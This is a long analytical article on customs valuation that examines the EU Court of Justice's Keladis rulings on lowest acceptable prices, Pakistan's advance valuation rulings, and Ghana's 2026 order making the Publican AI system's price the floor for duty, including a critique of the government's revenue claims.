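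By then officers could no longer inspect the goods, and the invoices described them only in general terms. Customs therefore could not establish the prices paid to the Turkish suppliers or the value of identical or similar goods. It turned to a monitoring tool that OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, had built for assessing risk, and used the tool's lowest acceptable price (LAP), half of a cleaned average import price, as the customs value.

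On this basis Greek customs calculated that the importers had evaded €6,211,300 in VAT, or about €21,500 for each declaration. That total is based on the gap between the LAP and the declared values, so its accuracy depends on the LAP. The true loss was larger if the suppliers had charged more than the LAP, and smaller if some of the textiles really cost less.

HF argued in the administrative court in Thessaloniki that customs could not lawfully base a value on import price statistics. The Greek court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, together with a second case on similar facts. The Court of Justice ruled on both on 29 January 2026, in *Keladis I* and *Keladis II*.

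### The route to the fallback method

The judges first considered the order of valuation methods. According to Baker McKenzie's analysis, they held that threshold values such as LAPs cannot be used in any of the first five, because those methods need details of particular goods and sales that an average lacks.

In *Keladis*, customs couldn't search for matching goods, because an officer with an invoice for "textile products" and no sample doesn't know whether to look for towels or dresses. Customs could therefore use the fallback method, which allows it to apply the earlier methods with "reasonable flexibility" and use data available in the EU.

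The judges then relied on a duty outside customs law, Article 325 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which obliges member states to protect the EU's financial interests against fraud. According to the summary published by the Court of Justice of the European Union, this duty means that customs must establish some value even if the importer's information is too vague or unreliable to use. Given that need and the flexibility of the fallback method, the judges accepted that a LAP counts as available data and may be used to set the value.

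Most of the judgment concerned the old Community Customs Code, which applied until the end of April 2016, but the judges said their conclusions also hold under the current Union Customs Code. They noted that the current rules permit "other appropriate methods" if applying the usual valuation methods with reasonable flexibility still yields no value. A customs office that rejects an invoice today can therefore rely on *Keladis*.

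The argument from Article 325 shows that customs needs some figure when an invoice is vague, since smugglers would otherwise write vague invoices on purpose, but not that the figure should be half the average. An accepted price for the same supplier's goods, a market price for the cheapest plausible textiles or the full average would also protect the EU's budget.

The authorities' timing also helped create the conditions for this last resort. Customs released the goods in 2014 and examined the declarations two years later, when it could no longer inspect the goods. Customs agencies have good reasons to release goods quickly and check afterwards, and the importers were responsible for the vague invoices. But an agency that routinely waits until the goods have gone will reach the last resort rather often. It could reduce the problem by photographing or sampling consignments priced below the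 LAP before releasing them.

### When a LAP becomes a minimum value

HF's objection that the LAP works like a minimum value is hard to dismiss. Customs raised the declared values to a preset figure, as Colombia had done with its indicative prices. The judges said, in the paragraph Biermasz regards as the heart of the judgment, that using LAPs could breach the ban on minimum values if the practice were "systematic in nature" and importers weren't allowed to justify their lower prices. They took this from the non-binding opinion that the Advocate General gives the Court before it rules.

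Read literally, the paragraph means that customs breaches the ban only if it commits both faults, so it could apply the LAP to every low declaration as long as it heard each importer first. Biermasz reads it more strictly and says that either fault is enough. The Court's summary supports the stricter reading, because it allows LAPs only as a last resort and only if the importer has a chance to justify the lower price. On that reading, an agency that goes straight from a low price to the LAP breaches the ban even if it holds hearings.

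The judges also did not explain how often customs must use a LAP before the practice becomes systematic. A program that compares every declaration with a LAP is systematic by design, but customs may use it only to choose which files to examine. If customs then replaces the declared price in nearly all of those files, the LAP looks like a minimum value. The share of declarations below the LAP that customs eventually accepts would be useful evidence, and an agency could easily publish it.

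The opportunity to justify a price turns a floor into a presumption, but it doesn't make the LAP an estimate of what the importer paid. If the shirt importer's records are incomplete, the duty is $1,000, the same as under a floor set at the LAP. For an importer who can't prove the price, the only difference between the two systems is that the importer receives a letter asking for evidence.

The difference matters to importers who can prove their declared price, and it separates *Keladis* from the Colombian scheme. But whether they can prove it depends on what evidence customs will accept and how late it asks. An importer challenged at the port can show customs the shirts, but in a later examination the importer has only documents, and by the time customs applies the LAP it has already found the invoice inadequate. Biermasz suggests that traders in unbranded bulk goods keep proof of payment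 and evidence of the quality of the goods, the purchasing conditions and comparable transactions. This is good advice, but it works better for a company with a customs lawyer than for someone who buys leftover stock at a warehouse.

Biermasz, whose firm advises and litigates for companies in such disputes, also questions how typical the facts of *Keladis* are. She says that in many cases there is no smuggling or intent to undervalue, and customs decides after the doubt procedure that a price is "not plausible" and falls back on a reference value. She attributes some very low prices to the way ultra-fast fashion brands operate. They produce large volumes of many variants of a garment, expecting a few to succeed and pay for the rest, and clear unsold stock at a deep discount, sometimes below cost. The clearance buyer in the earlier example is therefore a normal part of the clothing trade. It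 is a fair criticism that a rule developed for a suspected smuggling ring will mostly be applied to buyers like this one.

### Why half the average?

The 50% is a tolerance that keeps officers from spending time on ordinary cheap goods. There is no statistical reason to think that undervalued goods cost half the average. If an agency wanted more checks and raised the tolerance to 60%, the LAP for shirts would rise from $5 to $6. If the LAP were used only to select consignments, honest importers would lose some time. If it set the customs value, the duty on the shirts would rise from $1,000 to $1,200 because of a decision about officers' workload.

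The earlier example of 10,000 consignments illustrates the errors. Customs asked 2,200 flagged importers for proof, and 1,530 had no convincing papers. Of these, 200 were honest and 1,330 had undervalued their goods. Suppose each of the 1,530 declared 1,000 kg of shirts at $4 a kilogram, the honest importers had paid that price, and the others had paid $7.

| Figure used as customs value | 200 honest importers | 1,330 who undervalued |
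|---|---|---|
| LAP, $5 | Overcharged by $40,000 | Undercharged by $532,000 |
| Benchmark average, $10 | Overcharged by $240,000 | Overcharged by $798,000 |

The LAP is wrong for everyone in the table, but it overcharges the honest importers by much less. The best argument for the halved figure is that it limits the harm to honest importers when customs can't tell who they are. But it also lets cheats keep part of what they tried to save. An importer who paid $7 and declared $4 tried to avoid $600 in duty. After customs applies the LAP, the importer pays $200 more and still saves $400, so only a fine or a criminal penalty would make the attempt unprofitable.

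A single figure of about $6.61 a kilogram would give the right total for these 1,530 importers, but customs couldn't calculate it without knowing how many had cheated and what they had paid, and it doesn't know either. The half-average therefore can't be defended as a best estimate. At most, it is a cautious lower limit on what a typical consignment is probably worth, which is uncomfortably close to the definition of a minimum value.

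Prodromidis and Lappas's objections to the tool also become more serious here, because a choice such as giving every member state equal weight now affects the amount of duty as well as the choice of whom to check.

The importers in *Keladis* had also chosen a simplified procedure under which customs treats a mixed consignment as if everything in it belonged to the tariff code with the highest duty rate. The judges held that customs could reassess the value on the same basis. The procedure saves work for both sides at the border, but it could produce odd results with a LAP. If an importer had declared coats and socks together under the code for coats, customs would presumably value the socks by the kilogram as coats. The result isn't exactly unfair, because the importer chose the procedure, but it moves the customs value even further from any price that somebody paid.

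People who know little about the price may also have to pay the bill. According to Biermasz, Greek law treats a person deemed to own the goods as liable for import VAT, and the authorities pursued an employee in the commercial chain as well as the importer. The judges allowed this if national law expressly designates such people as liable. An employee may have no access to the contract or bank records, so the chance to justify a lower price would help the employee less than the company.

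### How old the data may be

The LAP in *Keladis* used 48 months of data. The judges held that the imports used in the statistics must have taken place at or about the same time as those under examination. They took a 90-day period from the deductive method, which uses resale prices from around the time of import, and said customs could vary it with reasonable flexibility.

The lawyers disagree about what this means for the 48 months. Baker McKenzie reads the judgment as accepting them in exceptional circumstances, when customs needs older data to protect the EU's revenue. Biermasz says the Court considered the period problematic and would allow old statistics only if customs had no alternative and explained why. Both treat 90 days as the starting point and differ mainly on how hard it is to depart from it. If protecting revenue is a sufficient reason, customs could routinely use older data,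 because it can give that reason whenever it suspects undervaluation.

The choice of averaging period can decide a case. Suppose shirts averaged $10 a kilogram over 48 months but only $7.50 in the three months around the import. The LAP is $5 on the long average and $3.75 on the short one, so an importer who declared $4 would face an increase only under the long average. A swing this large is realistic for clothing, given the monthly price gaps that Prodromidis and Lappas found.

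The monthly version of the EU tool would come closer to the 90-day standard but would use less data. The steadier four-year average is often good enough for screening. To set duty, customs would do better to calculate both figures and explain any difference, or to use the lower one.

### Estimating a country's losses

The Court had already accepted statistical prices for a different purpose in its judgment of 8 March 2022 in *Commission v United Kingdom*. OLAF had warned member states for years about extremely low declared values for Chinese textiles and footwear, and had recommended using price thresholds to pick out suspicious imports. The Commission said the UK had failed to act on this and had let undervalued goods through between 2011 and 2017. It claimed about €2.7 billion in customs duties that the EU's budget should have received.

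The judges found that the UK had broken its obligations. They accepted in principle that the Commission could use statistics to estimate the loss, because British customs had released the goods without proper checks and nobody could now value them one by one. But they did not accept the full amount, and left the Commission to recalculate it.

An average is much better suited to this task than to valuing a single consignment. The three invented importers from the earlier comparison each bought 1,000 kg of shirts, paying $4, $7 and $15 a kilogram. Their true average is $8.67 a kilogram, and together they owe $5,200 in duty.

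| Importer | Duty owed | Duty on the average price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance sale | $800 | $1,733 | $933 too much |
| Plain shirts | $1,400 | $1,733 | $333 too much |
| Designer shirts | $3,000 | $1,733 | $1,267 too little |
| Total | $5,200 | $5,200 | None (after rounding) |

All three bills are wrong, but the errors cancel out, so the total is exactly right. The errors therefore don't matter in a dispute between the Commission and a government over the total, but an importer who owes $800 isn't helped by somebody else paying too little.

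The cancellation works only if the average comes from the right population. An average price for all shirts would overstate a country's losses if the suspicious consignments really did contain cheaper shirts, which was one reason to question the Commission's sum. But a government has statisticians who can make this argument about how to calculate the average.

The two judgments also differ in who was responsible for the missing evidence. The British authorities had failed to collect it, so it was reasonable for the UK to bear the uncertainty. In *Keladis* the importers had supplied vague descriptions, while customs had let two years pass. Putting the whole risk on the importer is easier to justify if the importer's documents caused the problem than if customs could have solved it with a timely inspection.

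*Commission v United Kingdom* also changed the incentives of customs agencies. A government that ignores prices below the LAP may have to compensate the EU's budget, whereas one that wrongly bills an importer usually faces only an appeal. Officers would therefore tend to favour the figure that protects their own government.

### Data closer to the missing price

Customs can often find a better basis for valuation than a lowest acceptable price (LAP), even under the fallback method. In *Baltic Master* (2022), a Lithuanian company had imported air-conditioner parts from Malaysia, and customs rejected its declared values. The officers instead used prices from a national database for goods that shared the same tariff code but were not legally "similar goods". The Court allowed this under the fallback method, provided that the earlier methods had failed.

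The Court of Justice of the European Union repeated the principle in *Keladis*, describing the permitted data as relating to goods with the same code and from the same seller. A figure based on such data has two advantages over an EU-wide average. It comes from declarations that customs can identify, and it reflects what this seller charges. If customs had accepted $6 a kilogram for other shirts from the same factory, the duty on the invented consignment would be $1,200. The importer could then make a specific objection, such as that the earlier shirts were heavier or branded.

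The prices might still be unsuitable, since the same seller may offer both cheap and expensive goods under one code. And a database made up of prices that customs had already raised would reflect the agency's own earlier decisions. But an importer is much more likely to expose either problem in a handful of entries than in an average for the whole EU.

The General Court went further in *Lidikar* (2026). VATupdate's *EU court upholds use of foreign export prices in customs valuation* (2026) reports that the court held that EU customs may use export price data from other countries under the fallback method. Customs must have obtained the data lawfully through customs cooperation, for instance under the agreement between the EU and Canada. It may use the data in later audits, especially if it has reasonable doubts about the declared price and the importer can't provide enough evidence.

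The judges said that information EU customs has lawfully received is "available in" the EU, wherever it came from. This meets the importer's likely objection that foreign data aren't available there. Their answer seems right, because otherwise an officer would be forbidden to read a document already in the file.

Export records can show how much an importer has under-declared, which a LAP can't. Suppose the importer with the forged invoice declared $4 a shirt in the EU, but the supplier declared $7 for the same shirts when they left Canada. The export record would reveal the missing $3, and the duty would be $1,400, which is what the importer owes. The duty would have been $1,000 under a LAP and $2,000 under the benchmark.

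Article 7.2 forbids customs to base a value on the price of goods exported to a country other than the country of importation. Customs therefore could not use the supplier's price for shirts sent to Mexico, even if the shirts were identical. The ban would also cover an average of all Canadian export prices, unless customs could separate the sales to its own market. Exporters have reasons to declare false values, such as moving money abroad or claiming larger tax refunds, so customs should check a foreign record like any other evidence.

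Treating the LAP as a last resort implies that customs must look for such records before using one, though *Keladis* doesn't expressly say so. An officer who has an export declaration for the consignment, or accepted prices for the same seller, doesn't need half an EU average. As customs agencies exchange more data, there should be fewer cases in which they have only a LAP to use.

### Pakistan's published values

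Section 25A of Pakistan's Customs Act 1969 allows customs to determine a value in advance for any goods or category of goods, instead of valuing each consignment. It applies "notwithstanding" section 25, which contains valuation methods modelled on the WTO's, but customs still follows whichever of those methods is applicable. The resulting valuation ruling lists a value for each product, often in dollars per kilogram, and that value applies to later imports until customs revises or withdraws it.

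The rulings usually work through the methods in order. Customs typically reports that it couldn't rely on transaction values because the importers' documents were insufficient, and that the prices of identical and similar goods varied too much. It then surveys the local market, calculates backwards from resale prices or uses the fallback method, and publishes the result. On paper, the rulings follow the sequence more closely than Colombia did.

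But the sequence is supposed to be used to value one sale. The poor documents of some shirt importers are not evidence about an importer whose contract and bank transfer for $4 a kilogram are complete. If a ruling sets shirts at $5 a kilogram, that importer pays $1,000 in duty. Rulings also routinely require officers to use the declared value if it is higher, so a declaration of $6 would lead to a duty of $1,200. The panel in *Colombia – Ports of Entry* condemned this combined rule.

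An importer can ask the Director General of Valuation to revise a ruling, but the Act allows only 30 days from the date of the ruling. A trader who first imports shirts six months later has missed the deadline. Even a timely request concerns the general figure, so the trader must show that $5 is wrong for shirts as a class, whereas under *Keladis* the trader would only have to show that this consignment cost $4.

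Pakistan's courts have generally left the power in place and examined how customs exercised it. They have set rulings aside when the valuation directorate skipped the earlier valuation methods without adequate explanation. This gives the directorate a reason to do its research properly and has probably improved some of its figures. But an honest importer who paid less than the value in a ruling still has no right to pay duty on the lower price, because a carefully researched ruling is binding too.

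Publishing the values has an advantage over the EU's approach. Traders can look up the value before they order, calculate the duty and decide whether the shirts are worth buying, whereas an EU importer may first learn of a LAP when customs applies it. A published value also leaves less room for an officer to demand money in return for a lower one. These benefits explain why traders sometimes tolerate fixed values. But the benefits come from making the value predictable, and the importer of $4 shirts still pays an effective duty of 25% on goods that the tariff taxes at 20%.

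## Ghana's order making AI output the primary basis for valuation

In March 2026 the Ghana Revenue Authority (GRA) ordered customs officers to treat the figure produced by an AI system called Publican as the primary basis for valuation and, according to press reports, never to go below it. Traders in Ghana learn this figure only after filing a declaration, when Publican compares it with the declared price, whereas traders in Pakistan can look up the customs value of shirts before ordering them.

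### The supplier and its contract

In November 2025, Parliament approved an agreement between the GRA and Truedare Investment Limited (Okine, 2025, *Parliament approves GRA-Truedare deal to digitise customs tracking*). The memorandum behind the vote was Parliament of Ghana's *Request For Approval Of Publican Digital Inspection Solution Agreement* (2025). Truedare is a Cyprus company, and members of Parliament heard that its system would cost the state nothing extra, according to Class FM's *GRA/Truedare contract sparks outrage over potential system duplication*.

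The Traders Advocacy Group Ghana (TAGG) opposed the deal from the start. Its president alleged in Class FM's *TAGG President criticises Parliament over Truedare port digitalisation contract* that Truedare was about a year old and had no track record in digitising ports. Another critic claims in GhanaWeb's *President Mahama GRA and MoF must terminate Truedare Customs deal* that Truedare receives about 13% of the additional revenue. This figure is hearsay, and the same writer had earlier assumed 20%. But if it is roughly right, Truedare earns more whenever Publican raises the duty, even if the importer did not cheat.

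The contract could settle the point, but the GRA refused to release a copy because it contained confidential commercial interests of a third party. TAGG applied for judicial review on 5 March 2026 to get access to it, and on 26 March the High Court in Accra adjourned the case to 18 April so that the GRA could file its defence, according to The Law Platform (2026). The case is about access to the contract, so even a win for the traders would not decide whether customs may use Publican's figures to set duty.

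### From pilot to order

The GRA's Commissioner-General, Anthony Kwasi Sarpong, said a review of five years of data had found more than GH¢11 billion (roughly $1 billion) in revenue lost to misclassification, under-declaration and irregular valuation. In NewsGhana's *AGI and GRA Meet Over Publican AI as Port Dispute Intensifies* (2026), he blames collusion among some shipping staff, customs officers and importers. That suspicion gives the GRA a reason to limit its officers' discretion. At the launch, the deputy finance minister, Thomas Nyarko Ampem, promised "accurate duty determination" with less discretion, according to MyJoyOnline's *GRA launches AI powered system to boost revenue and curb customs fraud*.

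Officials first tried Publican on five importers, who paid GH¢25 million in liabilities. A pilot followed in February at Tema, the country's main port, and Ampem said it had flagged discrepancies worth an average of $3 million a day. Graphic Online's *Customs AI rakes in millions a day* also repeats the government's forecast that full use would raise customs revenue by 40 to 45%.

The order came on 10 March and took effect on 12 March. Atawoge's *Publican AI rollout not unilateral* (2026) gives its title as "Directive on the Use of the Publican AI System for Imports Clearance Assessment". The public knows its terms only from journalists' paraphrases, chiefly those in GhanaWeb's *GRA orders mandatory use of Publican AI system for all import clearances* (2026) and RegTech Africa's *Ghana* (2026), which agree on the substance.

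1. Officers must rely on Publican's data, risk assessments and outputs as the primary basis for their decisions.
2. They may not finalise a valuation without referring to Publican's value.
3. They may not complete an assessment on a lower figure.
4. If an officer's own valuation equals or exceeds Publican's, the officer's valuation applies.
5. Importers who disagree must submit their documents to a new Publican AI System Secretariat, because local officers may not hear these disputes.
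6. Officers who don't use Publican as their primary tool risk disciplinary action.

The order's third term restricts officers more than the words "primary basis", which attracted most of the attention. Those words alone could still let an officer start from Publican's $10 for the shirts, read the contract and the bank transfer, and settle on $4. The third term requires the officer to charge at least $2,000 in duty, however good the documents are, and leaves the importer to take the case to the Secretariat.

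The officer cannot go below the model's figure. Whether the figure also binds the agency depends on the Secretariat. If the Secretariat accepts bank records as proof of the $4 price, the importer eventually pays $800. If it checks only whether Publican used the right tariff code, the importer still owes $2,000. The press accounts explain where to send a dispute but not what the importer has to prove.

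The rule also addresses only half of the corruption problem. It stops officers from taking bribes to assign low values, but an officer can still threaten to assess the shirts at $12 and ask for money to settle at $10, because the order sets no upper limit on the values officers can assign.

### How Publican arrives at a price

Publican works alongside the Integrated Customs Management System (ICUMS), the platform on which importers file declarations and customs clears goods. Officials quoted in *GRA says Publican AI boosting revenue mobilisation, trade compliance* (Nunoo, 2026) say Publican analyses information on importers and exporters, bank transfers, invoices, bills of lading, packing lists and past customs records. It also compares prices with international trade data and online prices. The government says a check that used to take officers two hours now takes about five minutes.

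The developers have not published the calculation. The fullest description is in MyJoyOnline's commentary *How Publican AI Sees Your Declaration*, which is based on information from meetings with traders. It describes a price range with three points, called A, B and C.

- If the declared value lies between A and C, it is commercially plausible. The officer may accept it, ask for a clarification or adjust it within the range.
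- If it lies well below A, customs asks for more evidence, such as bank transfers, export declarations and proof of who the supplier is.
- If the officer still isn't satisfied, the value moves straight to B.

Suppose the points for the shirts were $5, $10 and $15 a kilogram.

| Declared price per kg | Evidence | Value per kg | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.10 | Not requested | $5.10 | $1,020 |
| $4.90 | Requested, incomplete | $10 | $2,000 |
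| $4 | Requested, convincing | $4 | $800 |

The importers in the top two rows differ by only twenty cents a kilogram, but one pays nearly twice as much duty as the other. According to the commentary, this jump upset traders most, as they expected a value between A and B. Their expectation was reasonable, since under the WTO's rules an earlier accepted sale of identical shirts at $6 would produce such a value. The jump also benefits anyone who can guess A. An importer who paid $10 but declared $5.10 would pay $1,020 in duty and might never have to produce a document.

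This description doesn't fit the March order very well. If officers may not go below B, they can't accept $5.10 even though it lies inside the range. If they may not go below A, they can accept $5.10 but not the fully documented $4. The second reading is more likely, because the government says Publican cleared about three-quarters of declarations at the declared value, which would have been unlikely with a floor in the middle of the range. On either reading, the importer with the best evidence in the table can pay $800 only with the Secretariat's help.

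### Section 68(3) of the Customs Act

On 30 March a coalition of freight forwarders, customs brokers, importers and traders held a press conference in Tema. Paul Kobina Mensah, general secretary of the Ghana Institute of Freight Forwarders (GIFF), argued that the order broke section 68(3) of the Customs Act, 2015, which prohibits customs from basing a value on the higher of two alternatives. He adds in GhanaWeb's *Review Publican AI system at the ports* (2026) that sections 67 and 68 make transaction value the main method and set the sequence for using the others. He also calls Publican's values "arbitrary and fictitious".

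The strongest charge is that officers must use the higher of two values. If the press accounts are accurate, an officer with a value of $4 and a Publican value of $10 must use $10, while one with a value of $12 must use $12. The Act prohibits this rule, and the WTO panel condemned the same rule in Colombia's indicative prices under Article 7.2 of the valuation agreement. Through no fault of the traders, the calculation remains secret, which makes the charge of "arbitrary and fictitious" values harder to support.

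The Ministry of Finance replied that Publican is a tool to assist decisions and flags only values that are too low. The ministry said that since 11 March Publican had endorsed 75.3% of declarations and flagged 24.7% as below accepted global values, according to Graphic Online's *Freight forwarders, importers raise concern over Publican AI* (2026). Ministry sources also pointed out that Parliament had approved the agreement.

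None of this answers Mensah's argument. Any minimum value affects only low declarations, so the 75.3% would look the same even if the minimum were unlawful. The 24.7% does suggest that Publican compares prices with something more lenient than the average, since comparing them with the average would probably flag about half of all honest declarations. Parliament doesn't amend the Customs Act by approving an agreement with a supplier.

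The government could make a better argument that an officer's $4 is only a proposal until the Secretariat has reviewed it, so nobody is choosing between two customs values. That might succeed if the Secretariat actually decided each case on its evidence before the importer had to pay. It would fail if most importers gave up and paid, because the higher figure would then determine the duty in practice. A Ghanaian court could look at that practice rather than the official label, as the WTO panel did with Colombia.

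### Traders on both sides

The Ghana Union of Traders' Associations (GUTA) and the other groups began a strike on 13 April over unpredictable duty, slow clearance, rising storage costs and the lack of a working appeals process. According to an earlier NewsGhana report, *Government Defends Ports AI as Trade Groups Set Deadline* (2026), the groups argued that Publican couldn't fairly value used goods such as engines from scrap markets. They also feared that money laundering had inflated some prices in global trade data, which would inflate the benchmarks applied to honest importers.

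Having to travel to Accra made the disputes more expensive. Akenteng (2026), in *All you need to know about Ghana's Publican AI System*, reports that freight forwarders complained about having to go to the Secretariat there from as far away as Paga, on the northern border. A trader with one small consignment may find it cheaper to pay an extra $1,200 than to make that journey while the goods sit in the port.

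Business was never united against Publican, however. The Association of Ghana Industries (AGI), which the press had listed as a member of the protesting coalition, came out in support after the GRA demonstrated the system to its members. Graphic Online's *AGI throws weight behind Customs AI valuation system* reports that the AGI's president attached a condition to this support. He wanted prices specific to the country of origin, because averaged global prices could distort values. Manufacturers also have a commercial interest in the dispute. Many compete with imports, so they benefit from high valuations of rivals' finished goods but not of their own raw materials.

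The Importers and Exporters Association of Ghana also backed the rollout. Its executive secretary, Samson Asaki Awingobit, said Publican would bring parity and fairness, though he wanted an exception for businesses with very little capital (Animah, in *Importers Association backs publican AI rollout for fairer port system*). By August he had made the association's continued support conditional on improvements. He recalled that identical goods used to attract different duty depending on the officer, but said that assessments for similar consignments still fluctuate and disputes still take too long (Nunoo, 2026, in *Publican AI increases assessed customs collections by $300m*).

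His complaint about fluctuation matters because consistency is the main advantage a model should have over a group of officers. Some fluctuation is normal, since prices change and Publican uses current data. But an importer who can't see the calculation can't tell whether a valuation changed because of the market or the software.

### The GH¢14 million Toyota

The most striking example in the debate is a used 2012 Toyota Voxy minivan. In April, Amoako-Mensah (2026) wrote in *Publican AI and Customs Valuation* that a recent bill of entry had valued the car at nearly GH¢14 million, well over a million dollars at the year's exchange rates, and charged about GH¢7.96 million in duties. He runs a logistics firm, according to the version of the column in African Eye Report, and is presumably familiar with bills of entry. But the column doesn't reproduce the document or identify the importer.

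Publican also probably had nothing to do with the figure. The finance minister told Parliament in July that Publican did not yet cover vehicles, and the MyJoyOnline commentary attributes a similar statement about used vehicles to Sarpong. If the bill exists, a clerical error is a more likely explanation. Moving the decimal point two places gives GH¢140,000, or about $12,000, a conceivable amount for such a car.

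The Voxy is therefore poor evidence against Publican, but used goods remain a problem. The government plans to add vehicles in the next phase and describes them as the largest source of customs revenue. A model given a car's make and year but not its mileage or condition will then set minimum values for goods that vary a great deal.

### The review panel and the rule in late 2026

Two weeks after the order, Ampem announced that a committee, instead of a single officer, would hear valuation disputes twice a week. He said this would make collusion harder, and it probably does, since an importer would have to bribe several people instead of one. Sarpong later promised to resolve disputes within 48 hours.

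The two commitments conflict. If the committee sits twice a week, at least one gap between sittings must be four days or longer. If it met on Tuesdays and Thursdays, an importer who filed on Thursday evening would wait until Tuesday for a hearing. To keep its promise, the GRA would need more sittings, or officials with authority to decide cases between sittings. In late August, Awingobit was still asking for a time limit on appeals.

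The Secretariat that handles appeals against Publican's figures is also the Ministry of Finance's cited source for the revenue Publican has produced. Because the Secretariat reports a higher total whenever an importer loses, it is badly placed to judge importers' appeals, even if its staff are honest.

According to the MyJoyOnline commentary, the GRA later sought to correct the impression that Publican's outputs were binding and stressed that officers kept their discretion. In June a senior revenue officer told reporters that Publican was "just one of the tools" available to officers, and his colleagues said the existing appeal mechanisms remained open.

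These statements would matter more if they appeared in a new directive. An officer threatened with discipline is unlikely to rely on a remark at a media forum to accept $4 against a system value of $10. No reported amendment has removed the ban on lower figures, so the March order appears still to apply in late 2026, although officials now describe it in softer terms. No reported court ruling has tested it against section 68(3). The government laid a new Customs Bill before Parliament in July, with reforms that include deadlines for processing declarations, but the minister's summary contained no rule on the authority of Publican's figures.

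Even so, the public dispute has eased. On 30 November, Ghanaian Times' *Lead AI revolution … GIFF President urges freight forwarders* (2026) reported that the head of the institute that led the March protests was urging members to shape technological change rather than passively observe it. That may reflect acceptance of Publican or just a decision to live with it.

### Three revenue claims

Officials have defended Publican mainly with revenue figures, and three of these have circulated widely.

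- At a tax forum in Jakarta in October, the GRA said Publican had generated an additional GH¢1 billion in April alone (allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026)).
- The finance minister, Cassiel Ato Forson, said in July that monthly customs revenue had risen by about 17% (MyJoyOnline (2026)).
- Sarpong told West African tax officials in September that collections had risen from about $350 million to as much as $450 million a month, according to MyJoyOnline.

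The Ministry of Finance's *2026 Mid-year Fiscal Policy Review* (2026) is the best check on all three. It compares the revenue due on importers' declarations with the revenue due after Publican's intervention (figures rounded).

| Month in 2026 | As declared ($ million) | After Publican ($ million) | Difference ($ million) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February (pilot) | 53.4 | 67.6 | 14.2 | 26.7% |
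| March | 285.3 | 358.8 | 73.4 | 25.7% |
| April | 312.8 | 364.4 | 51.6 | 16.5% |
| May | 430.3 | 502.8 | 72.5 | 16.9% |
| June | 438.1 | 493.9 | 55.8 | 12.7% |
| 1–17 July | 210.5 | 245.6 | 35.2 | 16.7% |

Together with a very small amount from January, the differences come to about $303 million, or 17.5% of the declared total.

The April claim doesn't match this table. GNA's *Updates* (2025) gives an exchange rate of 10.92 cedis to the dollar in November 2025, and The Rio Times' *Ghana Aims to Cut US$3.5 Billion Food Bill* (2026) gives 11.68 a year later. At those rates, $51.6 million is about GH¢560 to 600 million. The GH¢1 billion may be the whole rise in customs revenue since 2025, or it may come from Ampem's March projection that $3 million a day would come to nearly a billion cedis a month.

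Forson's 17% is close to the total in the table, but the table compares two calculations for the same declarations, not one month's collections with the next. It also doesn't measure cash received. The ministry mostly calls these sums "assessed" collections, and an importer may still appeal against an assessment or fail to pay it. The assessed totals for May and June, $503 million and $494 million, are both above the $450 million that Sarpong gave as the highest monthly collections. Late payment, differences in coverage, or assessments that were later reduced or overturned might explain the gap.

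Sarpong credited the $100 million monthly rise he cited to better valuation and classification. But in the government's table, Publican accounts for an average of only $63 million a month from March to June, so more than a third of the rise needs another explanation.

### What else could raise receipts

Suppose customs flags 100 shirt consignments declared at $4 a kilogram, charges duty on $10 instead, and so assesses an extra $120,000. The monthly table would show the same $120,000 whether the importers had all really paid $10 and were evading that much duty, or had all paid $4 as declared and were overcharged by that amount.

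The ministry argues against the second possibility by pointing out that Publican raised the total value of imports by only 6.3% but revenue by 17.5%. In its view, this shows that Publican isn't raising values indiscriminately and is finding undervaluation where the risk is highest. It's fair to conclude that the increases weren't indiscriminate, because a uniform increase in values would raise revenue by about the same percentage. But the figures don't show that the goods were undervalued. Suppose importers declare $80,000 of machinery at 5% duty and $20,000 of shirts at 20%, for a total duty of $8,000. If customs raises the value of the shirts to $26,000, total value rises by 6% and duty by 15%, whether or not the shirts were worth the extra $6,000.

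Changes to tariff codes and origin claims can also raise revenue without any change in value. In one of the ministry's cases, Publican flagged the code for a shipment of IT equipment, and customs moved it from a 10% duty band to 20%. The correction may be right, but it doesn't show whether Publican's prices are accurate. The ministry reports GH¢48 million in customs duty from the case, but the importer had declared goods worth more than $3 million, on which a 20% duty is about GH¢7 million. Duty of GH¢48 million would require goods worth over $20 million, unless the total includes other taxes, penalties or further shipments.

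Import volumes may matter even more. Between April and June, the revenue due on importers' own declarations, before any correction by Publican, rose by $125 million, from $313 million to $438 million. That is far more than Publican added in any month. More goods may have arrived, or customs may have put more of its declarations through the system. Importers may also have started declaring honestly because they knew Publican would check. In that case the table understates Publican's effect, because it doesn't count fraud that importers decided not to attempt.

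Exchange rates complicate every comparison with earlier years. The cedi strengthened from 16.35 to the dollar in November 2024 to 10.92 a year later. The $800 duty on the shirts would have fallen from GH¢13,080 to GH¢8,736, so a rise in cedi revenue during such a period is more impressive than it looks, as the ministry points out. Dollar figures can exaggerate growth over the same period. Monthly revenue of GH¢4 billion is worth $245 million at the older rate and $366 million at the newer one, an increase of half even though cedi revenue is unchanged.

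The baseline for measuring the rise in revenue is also disputed. The ministry says customs revenue averaged about GH¢4 billion a month in 2025 and reached GH¢5.3 to 5.5 billion in 2026, a rise of about 32 to 38%. The critic of the Truedare deal puts 2025 revenue at GH¢56 billion, or nearly GH¢4.7 billion a month, which would make the rise 14 to 18%. He also calculates that past growth alone would have raised revenue to about GH¢68 billion in 2026, close to the GRA's target of GH¢67.54 billion.

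In late November, the head of the Customs Division told brokers that customs was still GH¢14.35 billion short of its annual target (allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026)). If the target was still GH¢67.54 billion, customs had collected about GH¢53 billion. The shortfall makes the forecast increase of 40 to 45% look very optimistic, but it doesn't prove that Publican has failed, because a strong cedi reduces revenue in cedis and the target may have been unrealistic.

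### What the individual cases add

The ministry's best evidence is a case about clinker, the material ground to make cement. A manufacturer importing clinker declared a price of 3 cents a kilogram. Publican flagged it because the same exporter had not previously sold clinker from that country at so low a price. Officers then obtained the bank transfer records and the invoice that the manufacturer had given its bank, which showed a price of 7.5 cents. Customs corrected the declaration and recovered more than GH¢3 million.

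In another case, a company that imported meters, cables and transformers declared unit prices such as $1.50 and $8,300 for products listed at $9.50 and $105,653.55 on the forms it used to send money abroad. The correction brought in over GH¢5 million, and an audit of earlier imports found another GH¢15 million owed.

These cases strongly support using Publican to detect fraud, but neither required treating its estimate as a minimum value. Once officers had the bank record, they could value the clinker at the 7.5 cents the buyer had paid. If Publican had estimated 9 cents, the March order would have required the officer to charge duty on that figure even though the evidence contradicted it.

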